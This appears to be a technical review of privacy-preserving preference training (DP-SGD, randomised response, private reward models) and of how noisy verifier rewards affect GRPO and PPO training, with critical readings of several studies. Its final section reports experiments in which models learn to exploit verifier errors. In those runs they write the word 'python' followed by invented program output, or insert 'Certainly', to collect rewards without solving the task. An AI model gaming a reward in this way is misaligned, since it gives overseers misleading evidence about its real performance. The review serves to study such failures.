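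The fixed maximum also let them analyse central noise that protects whole records. Their algorithm selects a model at random from a list of candidates, with exponentially higher probability for those with lower loss. In their bound, privacy multiplies the error by $1 + 1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is 4.2 at ε = 0.1, compared with $1/J = 20$ for local label noise. The constants in the two bounds may differ, but the comparison suggests how much a trusted data holder can reduce the error when ε is small. The algorithm would have to consider every possible language model, so it serves as a benchmark for practical methods.

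When randomised response runs on a phone, a label can be corrupted before or after the random flip. Someone who lies about their preference corrupts it before the flip, and the noise doesn't amplify the lie. Modifying the app to skip the randomisation, or editing the stored reports, counts as corruption after the flip and can have up to $1/J$ times as much influence, about 4 times at ε = 0.5. A developer who lowers ε to protect annotators therefore also has to protect the randomising code and the stored reports more carefully against tampering.

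## Adding noise to gradients and reward models

Noise on the preference label hides which answer the engineer marked, but the prompt about Parkinson's disease still goes into training unchanged. Developers usually use DP-SGD to protect the prompt, both answers and the label together. They have tried it at every stage of RLHF, and the results depend heavily on which model they train with it.

### Why protecting the whole record is harder

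When only the label is secret, the noise has to hide a single number, which multiplies a direction that anyone with the text could calculate. When the text is secret too, the direction also has to be hidden, and DP-SGD adds noise to the gradient of every trainable parameter. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of trainable parameters, so most private fine-tuning uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to it.

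Even with LoRA, the noise can be large. In Cho and Sun's experiments, the LoRA matrices had 102,400 trainable parameters, while the reward model had only 2,049. With gradients clipped to length 1 and σ = 1, the noise has a length of about 320 in the LoRA matrices and 45 in the reward model. The sum of the gradients from a batch of 64 records has a length of at most 64.

Clipping also reduces the influence of unusual records. Suppose 3 of the 64 records have gradients of length 20 and the rest have gradients of length 1. Those three account for about half of the total length before clipping and 5% after clipping to length 1.

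Cho and Sun argue that this is a particular problem when the noise goes into the language model. The DPO gradient contains the gradient of each answer's log-probability, which has no fixed maximum and can be very large for an unlikely answer, such as a refusal the model almost never gives. PPO's own clipping rule limits how much the objective rewards a change in an answer's probability, but it doesn't limit the length of a record's gradient. Raising the DP-SGD threshold isn't an easy fix, because the noise grows with it. In a synthetic test with a strong KL penalty, Cho and Sun found that higher thresholds made private DPO worse.

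Finally, either the data or the privacy budget ε has to be split among the stages of RLHF. Splitting the data leaves fewer records for each stage, and splitting ε means adding more noise in each.

### Private RLHF, stage by stage

In 2023, Wu and colleagues made all three stages of RLHF private by giving each its own data. For a summarisation task, they used 100,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 179,000 human comparisons for the reward model and 200,000 prompts for PPO.

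The reward model needs noise even if PPO adds noise later, because DP-SGD's accounting relies on each record being absent from most batches. Without noise, the reward model's scores would carry information from every comparison into every PPO batch, and this part of the accounting would fail. Wu and colleagues also limited PPO to one pass over each batch, instead of the four in standard code. In a test at ε = 4, extra passes did not improve the reward.

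The table shows average rewards for GPT-2 Medium, a model with about 350 million parameters.

| Task and stage | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, after PPO | 2.39 | 2.60 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.45 |
| Summaries, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Summaries, after PPO | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1.76 |

The film-review curve rises until about ε = 4 and then stays flat up to ε = 10, the largest finite budget tested. A developer might still gain from a budget above 4, because Wu and colleagues tuned the training settings only at ε = 4, and better settings might have raised the scores at other budgets. The largest GPT-2 model they tested kept improving, from 3.20 at ε = 4 to 3.38 at ε = 8. The film-review task used no human feedback, because a public sentiment classifier supplied the rewards.

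Summarization is closer to real preference training, and the private models did much worse on it. At ε = 4, PPO raised the reward by 0.27 over supervised fine-tuning, compared with 1.06 without noise. At ε = 1, PPO lowered the reward for all three model sizes, so stopping after supervised fine-tuning would have been better.

Part of that gap may have causes other than privacy. Limited computing power restricted private PPO to one pass through the summarisation data, compared with 100 for the film reviews. Wu and colleagues also scored every model with the noiseless reward model. The noiseless language models had been trained to score well on it, so they may have gained points by exploiting its errors.

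### A better optimiser for private DPO

In *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) replaced the optimiser in private training with DP-AdamW, a private version of AdamW, the usual choice for language models. AdamW scales each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients and shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Privacy noise makes the gradients look larger than they are, so DP-AdamW subtracts an estimate of the noise before scaling.

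They ran private DPO and PPO for three passes over a public dataset of instructions and preferences. A separate reward model then scored answers to 300 test prompts. The table gives the results of DPO on Llama-8B.

| Optimiser | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 4 | ε = 5 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-AdamW | 1.60 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.87 |
| DP-SGD | 1.52 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.64 | 1.61 | 1.65 |

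Chen and colleagues report gains of up to 15% over DP-SGD for privacy budgets between 2 and 5. Most of this improvement probably comes from the optimiser, since AdamW also leads by 14% without noise. The paper lists a single learning rate for all optimisers, but plain SGD usually needs a much higher one than AdamW, so DP-SGD may have been at a disadvantage.

The differences between budgets are hard to interpret too. At ε = 0, a model can't learn anything from the data, yet the six combinations of optimiser and method on Llama-8B score between 1.49 and 1.60. A gap of 0.1 may therefore not reflect how well a model learned people's preferences. DP-AdamW even scores lower at ε = 1 than at ε = 0.

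The stated budgets are also doubtful. The paper names the moments accountant as its method, but elsewhere explains that it doesn't directly apply, because the batches are drawn without replacement, and derives a more conservative rule. Under that rule, three passes at a total ε of 3 need a noise multiplier of about 7. With a million trainable parameters, the noise in each step would be 7,000 times as long as the clipped gradient. The table shows the private model matching one trained without noise, which would be very surprising with that much noise. A developer shouldn't choose a budget of 2 to 5 on this evidence.

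### Private RLHF on medical conversations

In *PrivMedChat*, Bhujel (2026) applied DP-SGD to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO, using doctor-patient conversations. All three stages drew on the same conversations, so their privacy budgets add up. In each preference pair, the doctor's real reply is always the preferred answer and the rejected one comes from a language model told to answer as a non-expert, so the pairs contain no human choices.

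Most of the scores hardly change with ε. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the doctor's reply, stays between 0.146 and 0.156 from ε = 1 to ε = 7. Bhujel concludes that developers can choose stronger privacy with little loss of quality. A test on 500 biomedical research questions, answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", suggests a different explanation for the stable scores.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Correct when the answer is "yes" | Correct when the answer is "no" |
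|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 55.4% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Private RLHF, ε = 1 | 55.2% | 97.1% | 4.6% |
| Private RLHF, ε = 3 | 53.6% | 88.0% | 12.7% |
| Private RLHF, ε = 5 | 54.6% | 93.5% | 8.1% |
| Private RLHF, ε = 7 | 54.6% | 95.3% | 4.6% |
| RLHF without noise | 63.6% | 82.6% | 52.0% |

About 55% of the questions have the answer "yes", so a model that always says "yes" scores about 55%. The original model said "yes" almost every time. Training without noise largely corrected this bias, but private training barely changed it at any privacy budget. The model had the bias before training began, although Bhujel calls it a known side effect of privacy noise. The curve is flat because the private models learned very little, which can't be seen from overall accuracy alone.

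Private PPO also seems to have changed the model very little. At ε = 1, the complete pipeline and private supervised fine-tuning alone have the same perplexity, 25.27, and almost identical results on six membership attacks. The two may have used the same fine-tuned checkpoint. If so, supervised fine-tuning had already used the whole privacy budget, and the pipeline's total ε was above 1.

The safety results support few conclusions, because each private RLHF model gave harmful advice in only one to four answers out of 500 (0.2% to 0.8%).

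### Noise only in the reward model

Cho and Sun add noise only when training the reward model, which takes the frozen Gemma-2B-IT language model's internal summary of a prompt and answer, a list of 2,048 numbers, and computes a weighted sum. Private training adjusts only the weights and one constant. If $\phi(x,y)$ is the list and $\theta$ the weights, the gradient for one comparison is, up to sign,

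$$\alpha\,\big(\phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

If no list is longer than $L$, no gradient can be longer than $2L$, so a developer can set the clipping threshold to $2L$ without shortening any gradients. This isn't possible when training the language model directly.

The finished reward model can rank answers without using any more of the privacy budget. Cho and Sun use it for best-of-N selection, in which the original model writes N answers to a user's prompt and the system returns the one with the highest private reward. Computing the exact best policy for that reward would be impractical because it would mean rescaling the probability of every possible answer.

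They demonstrate this on a prompt that asks for a chief executive's phone number, using a reward model trained at ε = 1. The selected answer was an invented phone number with 2 or 4 candidates and a refusal with 8, 16 or 32. The reward model can only choose from the original model's answers. If that model refuses 10% of the time, the chance of at least one refusal is 19% among 2 candidates and 97% among 32. If it refuses 1% of the time, the chance among 32 candidates is only 28%. Every extra candidate also adds computing time whenever someone uses the system.

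### What the theory predicts

Cho and Sun bound the final policy's shortfall from the best achievable value of the RLHF objective. For $n$ comparisons and a linear reward model with $d$ features, the bound is of order

$$\frac{d}{\beta n} + \frac{d}{\beta n^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The left-hand term is the error from limited data, and the right-hand term is the extra error from privacy. Doubling the number of comparisons halves the data error and divides the privacy error by four. The proof assumes that the true reward is linear in the features, that the features vary enough to identify it, and that the reference model gives reasonable probability to every answer a good policy might choose. The proof is for the exact policy, so it doesn't cover the extra error from best-of-N.

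They also prove a minimax lower bound, which limits how well any private method can do in the worst case. When β is fixed and ε is at most 1, the shortfall is at least of order $d/n$, as it would be without privacy. It is also at least of order $1/(n\varepsilon)$ or $d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$, whichever is smaller.

The proof compares two situations that differ only in which answer is best for one rare kind of prompt. A good method has to behave differently in the two, but differential privacy limits how much the few records that distinguish them can affect its behavior. The proof's hardest case therefore resembles the problem of learning about a rare harm.

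Comparing the two bounds gives three regimes:

| Number of comparisons | Main source of error | Do the bounds match? |
|---|---|---|
| Above $1/\varepsilon^2$ | Limited data | Yes |
| Between $d/\varepsilon$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$ | Privacy | Yes |
| Below both $d/\varepsilon$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$ | Privacy | Not shown |

The middle regime exists only if ε is below $1/d$. With 2,048 features, ε would have to be below 0.0005, so no realistic language model will be in this regime. At ε = 0.5, the formula makes the effect of privacy negligible with more than four comparisons, which is plainly too optimistic.

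The regimes leave out constants and logarithms, which can be very large. In the proof, the privacy term includes the factor $\log^2(n/\delta)\log(1/\delta)$, which is about 5,500 for 32,000 comparisons and δ = 10⁻⁵. With that factor, the privacy term at ε = 0.5 is about 70% as large as the data term instead of 0.01%, and other constants could move it further in either direction. The paper's simulations also show privacy having a larger effect than the simplified formula predicts. With seven features and 1,000 comparisons, the privacy term in that formula is negligible at both ε = 1 and ε = 2, yet the measured shortfall fell from about 0.043 at ε = 1 to 0.020 at ε = 2.

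### How often private training makes the model worse

The simulations also compared the method with private DPO and with a version of private RLHF that used half the data for the reward model and half for the policy. The table shows how many of 30 runs at ε = 1 ended with a policy worse than the reference policy.

| KL penalty β | Comparisons | Private reward model only | Private DPO | Private RLHF |
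|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 7% | 100% | 47% |
| 1 | 100 | 97% | 90% | 97% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0% | 3% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

With 1,000 comparisons, adding noise only to the reward model was the safest choice or tied for safest. With 100 comparisons, every method failed often, and private DPO did better when the penalty was weak. A developer with little data should therefore always compare the private model with the model they started from.

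### The Gemma results

For the language model test, Cho and Sun trained on 32,000 comparisons from Anthropic-HH and tested on 8,000 others. The scores are averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | Measure | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private DPO | Win rate | 51.9% (1.1) | 51.9% (1.1) | 52.0% (1.2) |
| Private RLHF | Win rate | 53.0% (1.2) | 52.9% (1.6) | 52.8% (1.7) |
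| Private reward model | Reward accuracy | 58.9% (0.5) | 59.4% (0.7) | 59.7% (0.6) |

The reward model scores clearly higher, but the two measures are different. Reward accuracy is how often the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. Win rate here is how often the language model gives the preferred answer a higher total probability, with no judge comparing answers. Total probability favours short answers. It also ignores the *change* in probability from the reference model, which is what DPO trains, so private DPO may have learned more than its score suggests. The comparison also doesn't directly measure the quality of the answers that best-of-N would select.

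Between ε = 0.5 and ε = 2, reward accuracy rises by 0.8 points, private DPO gains 0.1 and private RLHF loses 0.2. With only three seeds, all of these changes could be due to chance. Each batch contained only 0.2% of the records. At such low sampling rates, the noise changes more slowly than ε, so the noise levels at the three budgets differ less than the ε values do.

The reward model and private DPO may have flat curves for opposite reasons. Cho and Sun suggest that the reward model quickly learns everything a weighted sum of frozen features can express, so less noise doesn't help. Private DPO's accuracy may be close to 50% because the noise overwhelms it at all three privacy budgets. That would fit Jiang and colleagues' DP-SGD baseline on the same dataset, which barely learned even at ε = 16. A run without noise would help separate the two explanations, but Cho and Sun don't report one.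 Their results show that a small private reward model can learn something useful at ε = 0.5, but not how much the privacy noise reduces accuracy.

### Training without a reward model

Some reinforcement learning has no reward model to protect. For maths problems, a program can check each answer, and the sensitive data are the problems themselves. For such tasks, *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) adds the noise to the language model's gradients. The model writes $G$ answers to each problem, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. If the algorithm clipped each answer's gradient separately, one problem could still contribute $G$ times the clipping threshold, so it combines the answers into a single gradient per problem and clips that.

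With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at ε = 8, private training kept 85% of the noiseless improvement on the MATH benchmark and 90% on GSM8K, which tests school maths. It kept only 45% on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning. Zhao and colleagues found that noise reduces improvement most where the model has the most left to learn. A small loss on a task the model can already do is therefore weak evidence that the loss will be small for a behaviour it still has to learn, such as refusing a new kind of request.

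### Survey answers and the hidden factor of 20

*Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, from October 2026, compares three ways of adding noise, using data from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about politics, religion and social norms. The researchers used a language model to rewrite each of 94 questions 20 times, then trained models to predict the median answer of a group of respondents. Error is the average distance between the prediction and that answer, as a share of the scale.

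Randomised response sometimes replaces the median answer with another chosen at random. The exponential mechanism picks an answer at random, with higher probability for answers that more respondents gave. The researchers also tested DP-SGD. The table shows each method's best result with Qwen3.5-9B.

| Method | What the stated ε protects | ε at best result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | Nothing | – | 0.092 |
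| Randomised response | The group's answer in one training record | 16 | 0.089 |
| Exponential mechanism | One respondent's answer to one question | 32 | 0.129 |
| DP-SGD | One whole training record | 512.8 | 0.145 |

These curves aren't directly comparable. Randomised response hides a whole group's answer, while the exponential mechanism hides one person among many and so needs far less noise. If 1,000 people answer and the most popular option leads by 50, then under the exponential mechanism's formula the odds of picking that option over the runner-up are about 270,000 to 1 at ε = 0.5. Yet the reported curve keeps improving until about ε = 10, which the formula doesn't explain unless the groups were very small. The exponential mechanism also targets the most common answer, while the baseline uses the median, and that difference would remain even without noise.

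The rewrites cause a bigger problem, because all 20 versions of a question share the same true answer and the paper applies randomised response to each training record. If the code draws fresh noise for each version, the privacy budget for the group's answer to one question is 20ε, so a stated ε of 5 would really be 100. With four possible answers and ε = 1, each noisy label is correct 48% of the time, but the most common label among the 20 is correct about 90% of the time. DP-SGD has a similar problem, because changing one group's answer changes 20 records, so the group privacy bound can again reach 20ε.

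The researchers could avoid this for randomised response by drawing one noisy answer per question and using it in all 20 versions. At ε = 1, though, more than half of the questions would have a wrong label, and the curve at small privacy budgets would probably look much worse.

Randomised response did best at ε = 16, which is effectively training without privacy. With four possible answers, that setting would change a label in only about one dataset out of 2,000. Its small lead over the noiseless baseline must therefore come from chance or different training settings. The test set also contains only 19 distinct questions, each in 20 versions.

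DP-SGD probably couldn't have done well in this experiment, because 1,500 training records and batches of 32 give a very high noise-batch ratio. The results support using label noise when the questions are public and the dataset is small, but they don't establish a general ranking of the three methods.

### Which curves can be compared

The table collects the main results. "Gain kept" is the private model's improvement over the starting model as a share of the noiseless improvement.

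| Study and model | Data and measure | Unit protected | ε | Private | No noise | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-2 Medium | Film reviews, reward | Record | 4 | 2.93 | 3.45 | 86% |
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-2 Medium | Summaries, reward | Record | 4 | 0.92 | 1.76 | 49% |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama-8B | Instructions, reward | Record (accounting unclear) | 3 | 1.88 | 1.87 | 103% |
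| Bhujel, Llama-3-8B | Medical dialogue, accuracy on research questions | Record | 7 | 54.6% | 63.6% | None |
| Cho and Sun, Gemma-2B | Anthropic-HH, reward accuracy | Record | 2 | 59.7% | Not reported | Unknown |
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | Anthropic-HH, reward accuracy | Label | 1 | 63.6% | 64.8% | Unknown |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH, accuracy | Problem and its reference answer | 8 | +2.7 points | About +3 points | 85% |
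| *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qwen3.5-9B | Survey answers, error | Group's answer in one record | 16 | 0.089 | 0.092 | Unknown |

A developer can compare results from the study in one row if the model, data, unit and measure stay the same. Wu and colleagues' film-review curve meets this condition, although they tuned at only one budget. A developer can compare the results for Cho and Sun's reward model across budgets, but not with the win rates in the same table. Chen and colleagues used the same measure for all their optimisers, so the ranking may hold even if the stated budgets are wrong.

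Scores from different studies aren't comparable. Anthropic-HH appears twice, with 59.7% under record privacy and 63.6% under label privacy. The difference doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by protecting the prompt, because the models differ, Cho and Sun used a fifth as many comparisons, and the two reward accuracies measure different things. The share of the gain kept is somewhat more comparable, because it adjusts for the scale of each measure. It still depends on how well each team trained its noiseless model, and for the summaries it includes the improvement from supervised fine-tuning, which needed no preference data.

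To measure how much protecting the prompt lowers a model's scores, a developer would have to train the same model on the same comparisons under both kinds of privacy, tune each version at every privacy budget, and score them all the same way. None of these studies made this comparison for preference data.

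## How reward noise changes reinforcement learning

Privacy noise in human feedback makes some of the scores used in reinforcement learning wrong. Random errors mostly slow training down, but an error that recurs whenever the model writes a certain kind of answer can ruin it, even if such answers are rare at first. Most of the evidence comes from maths and programming, where a program can check every answer and researchers can compare training on noisy rewards with training on correct ones.

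### How GRPO turns rewards into learning

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a programming problem, and a verifier gives a reward of 1 to those that pass its tests and 0 to the rest. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each answer:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

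Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of the eight solutions pass, each of those two has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Now suppose the verifier makes mistakes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it rewards, and its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct answers it rejects. If the errors are otherwise random, a correct answer earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference between them is

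$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR},$$

the same Youden index that measures how much of a preference signal survives randomised response.

Let $b$ be the share of the model's answers that are wrong. The average reward is then $(1 - \text{FNR}) - Jb$. Subtracting this from the average rewards for correct and wrong answers leaves $Jb$ and $-J(1-b)$, respectively. A perfect verifier would give $b$ and $-(1-b)$, so independent errors multiply both by $J$. At $J = 0.6$, the training signal from each answer is, on average, 60% as strong as it should be.

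Dividing by the standard deviation σ changes this result, because the average gap between the advantages of correct and wrong answers becomes J/σ, and σ also depends on the noise. The table shows this gap when the verifier flips 20% of rewards at random, which gives J = 0.6.

| Wrong answers | Gap, no noise | Gap, 20% flipped | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.2 | 60% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.4 | 41% |
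| 1% | 10.1 | 1.5 | 15% |

Without noise, σ is small when wrong answers are rare, so GRPO heavily penalises the few that appear. Random flips keep σ large and remove most of that extra penalty. J therefore overstates how much of the signal remains for a rare behaviour.

### Three outcomes, depending on J

In January 2026, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived an equation for how the share of wrong answers changes during training. With learning rate η, it is

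$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(b)}\,\big[b(1-b)\big]^2.$$

One factor of $b(1-b)$ appears because GRPO needs both correct and wrong answers to compare. The other appears because a probability near 0 or 1 changes slowly as the model's internal scores change.

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. When J is positive, training gradually eliminates wrong answers. When J is zero, rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so training favours neither kind. When J is negative, wrong answers receive higher rewards than correct ones on average and eventually replace them. Randomised response gives a positive J at any ε above zero, so according to this equation it can slow learning but never reverse it.

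Rad and colleagues describe the effect of noise as "rate, not fate", meaning that as long as J is positive, noisy training ends in the same place as clean training but takes longer. They estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. The paper prints the ratio of the speeds as 1/J, but the equation implies that this ratio is J and that training time grows as 1/J.

Noise slows the removal of the last few wrong answers by even more than a factor of 1/J. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong and 20% of rewards are flipped, so that 1/J is 1.7. Solving the equation shows that reducing wrong answers to 10% takes 1.9 times as long as it would without noise, reducing them to 1% takes 3.8 times as long, and reducing them to 0.1% takes 11 times as long. A developer who stops after a fixed number of steps may therefore see good average accuracy even though the model has many more rare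 failures than it would have had without noise.

In RLHF, training settles where the KL penalty balances the push from the reward. A weaker reward signal therefore changes the outcome as well as the speed of training, leaving the model closer to the reference model however long training lasts. With a strong penalty, the improvement is proportional to J/σ. If 1% of the reference model's answers are wrong and 20% of rewards are flipped, the model improves only about 15% as much as it would without noise.

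Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. The model wrote eight solutions per problem, and the researchers flipped each test result independently at chosen rates. They used no KL penalty, trained for two passes through the data, and averaged the results of five runs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

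| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear, but it is unknown whether noisy training would eventually catch up, because every run stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy models still behind.

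The two results at J = 0.3 differ because their values of σ differ. Most solutions were wrong at the start, so a 70% false positive rate produced many undeserved rewards and a large σ. Training with only false negatives should have started about 2.3 times as fast as training with only false positives, according to the equation. The order would reverse for a model that is nearly always right, because a high false negative rate would then produce most of the errors.

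### What the flip rates mean in terms of ε

Randomised response with flip rate $q$ satisfies $\varepsilon = \ln\big((1-q)/q\big)$, and both error rates equal $q$, so J is $1 - 2q$.

| Flip rate | J | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 2.20 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.39 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

The experiments described here tested how reliable a verifier has to be, and their noise did not protect anyone's privacy. The ε values show only how much noise randomised response would add to a single yes-or-no reward.

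A real privacy guarantee would also depend on how often training uses the same confidential data. If a system scores eight model answers against one person's confidential answer and randomly flips each score separately, that person's total privacy loss can reach 8ε in a single training step. Flipping all eight scores together doesn't solve this, because anyone who sees the scores can still tell which model answers scored the same.

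### Training on flipped rewards

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems, using PPO without a KL penalty. For a random share of the questions, the researchers reversed the rewards of all four answers. With 40% of questions flipped (J = 0.2), accuracy on the 500 maths problems in MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% with correct rewards. The model therefore kept about 95% of its improvement. Training failed when 50% of questions were flipped.

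By contrast, the same noise reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy to zero when 30% of questions were flipped, even though J was 0.4 and the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts only slower learning.

Lv and colleagues think Qwen tolerates noisy rewards because it already learned to reason in pre-training, and even its wrong answers contain useful reasoning. To test this, they rewarded 40 reasoning phrases, such as "we know that", without checking any answers. Accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, before the model's reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space to answer. Wrong rewards may therefore have done little harm because Qwen hardly needed correct rewards to improve.

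The 72% result may also partly reflect the model's familiarity with the benchmark. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, cites a test in which models saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The related Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that Qwen had seen many of them in pre-training. The 72% result is therefore weak evidence that a model could learn an unfamiliar safety rule from feedback with 40% of the labels flipped.

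Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared several ways of flipping the same share of rewards. They trained models with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests. The reward was the share of tests passed, and they evaluated the models on 90 other problems with correct tests. The table shows the best score each model reached with 10% noise.

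| What the researchers flipped | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a group of answers together | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each test result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flipping whole groups reduced performance by at most one point, while flipping individual answers or results reduced it by three to nearly five. Most settings had only one or two runs, but the pattern appears in both models.

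Plesner and colleagues tested higher rates only for whole groups. With Qwen3-8B, the average score late in training stayed within one point of the clean score up to 20% noise and was two points lower at 30%. The confidence interval at 20% ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so the loss could exceed one point. At 40%, the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 81.4% without noise to 75.6%. They also deducted 0.25 whenever an answer had no properly marked code and never flipped this deduction, so some of the learning signal was always correct.

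Separate flips do more damage, probably because they give different rewards to equally good answers in a group. Suppose all eight of a model's answers are correct. Reversing all eight rewards together changes nothing, because the rewards are still equal and every advantage is still zero. If each reward has a separate 10% chance of being flipped, at least one flips in 57% of such groups. When exactly one flips, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65, although it is as good as the others. The resulting updates cancel on average, but they add a lot of random movement and become more common as the model improves.

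Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite. They flipped whole questions because they thought flipping individual answers would only make rewards sparser and have little effect on the final model. They used PPO, which compares an answer's reward with a trained estimate of the expected reward instead of with the rewards of other answers in its group, so the two teams' conclusions may each hold for their own algorithm. Randomised response on individual ratings corresponds to flipping answers individually, so for private feedback with GRPO, the figures for individual answers are a better guide than the small losses from flipping whole groups.

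### Why J alone does not predict the result

Two kinds of noise can have equal error rates and still give training different signals. For example, suppose the false positive and false negative rates are both 20%, so that J = 0.6. If a single random draw decides whether to flip every reward in a group, the advantages are correct 80% of the time and reversed 20% of the time. If one draw decides whether to flip the rewards for all the correct answers and a separate draw decides for the wrong ones, the advantages are correct 64% of the time, reversed 4% of the time and zero otherwise. Plesner and colleagues show that the average signal is 0.6 times the clean one in both cases, but its variance is twice as large with the single draw.

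The effect of noise also depends on the model and the training settings. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which independent flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes, but not PPO's usual limit on how far one update can move the model. In a short test, restoring that limit raised the score under noise by about six points. J measures only the average direction of learning, so a developer also needs to know how variable the signal is and how long training will last.

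The biggest problem is that J can change during training, because the false positive rate depends on which wrong answers the model writes. If the verifier always accepts one kind of wrong answer and the model starts writing more answers of that kind, a rate measured beforehand no longer applies.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this problem with sums of three to six decimal numbers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B with a variant of GRPO, using 32,000 different sums and four answers to each. In some runs the verifier made random errors. In others it made the same error whenever an answer had a certain property. The table shows accuracy on new sums.

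| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rewards a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rewards any answer within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Rewards any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
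| Rewards any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the trigger was "python", the model learned to write what looked like a program, followed by invented output. When it was "Certainly", the model added the word and mostly went on to do the sum properly. Once every answer contained the trigger, all rewards were equal and learning stopped, leaving the model's performance mediocre.

In the "python" runs, J never fell below zero because the verifier rewarded every correct answer, but the model's accuracy still collapsed. At the start, Qwen answered only about 21% of the sums correctly, whereas writing "python" always earned the reward. Rad and colleagues' equation doesn't account for this because it assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be rewarded.

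Egashira and colleagues tested 51 three-word phrases as triggers. To predict which would do harm, they averaged the true advantage of the answers containing each phrase. Common phrases that tended to appear in worse answers led to collapse, while phrases that tended to appear in better answers led to a plateau. Rare phrases that tended to appear in worse answers usually died out before the model could exploit them.

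A verifier with a lower initial error rate can produce a less accurate model. Verifiers that accepted near misses only above or only below the true value made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides. But the two models trained with these one-sided verifiers ended up less accurate, probably because the rewards pushed one to overestimate consistently and the other to underestimate.

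Mistaken rejections did much less damage in these tests. Even when the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost normally.

Gupta and Joshi find the same distinction across the wider literature. In one study they cite, the language model judging the answers favored phrases that sounded like the start of an argument, and during training 94% of the outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:". In another, incomplete software tests accepted wrong programs, but the model did not learn to exploit the tests over 800 steps, and its accuracy on new problems did not suffer. The evidence is narrow, however, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

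### When a reward model makes the noise permanent

The distinction between random and repeatable errors suggests that the effect of privacy noise depends on where it is added. Fresh noise in every reward gives the model nothing to exploit, because it favors no kind of answer on average. But noise added while training a reward model leaves errors that are fixed once that training ends, so the same answer gets the same wrong score every time.

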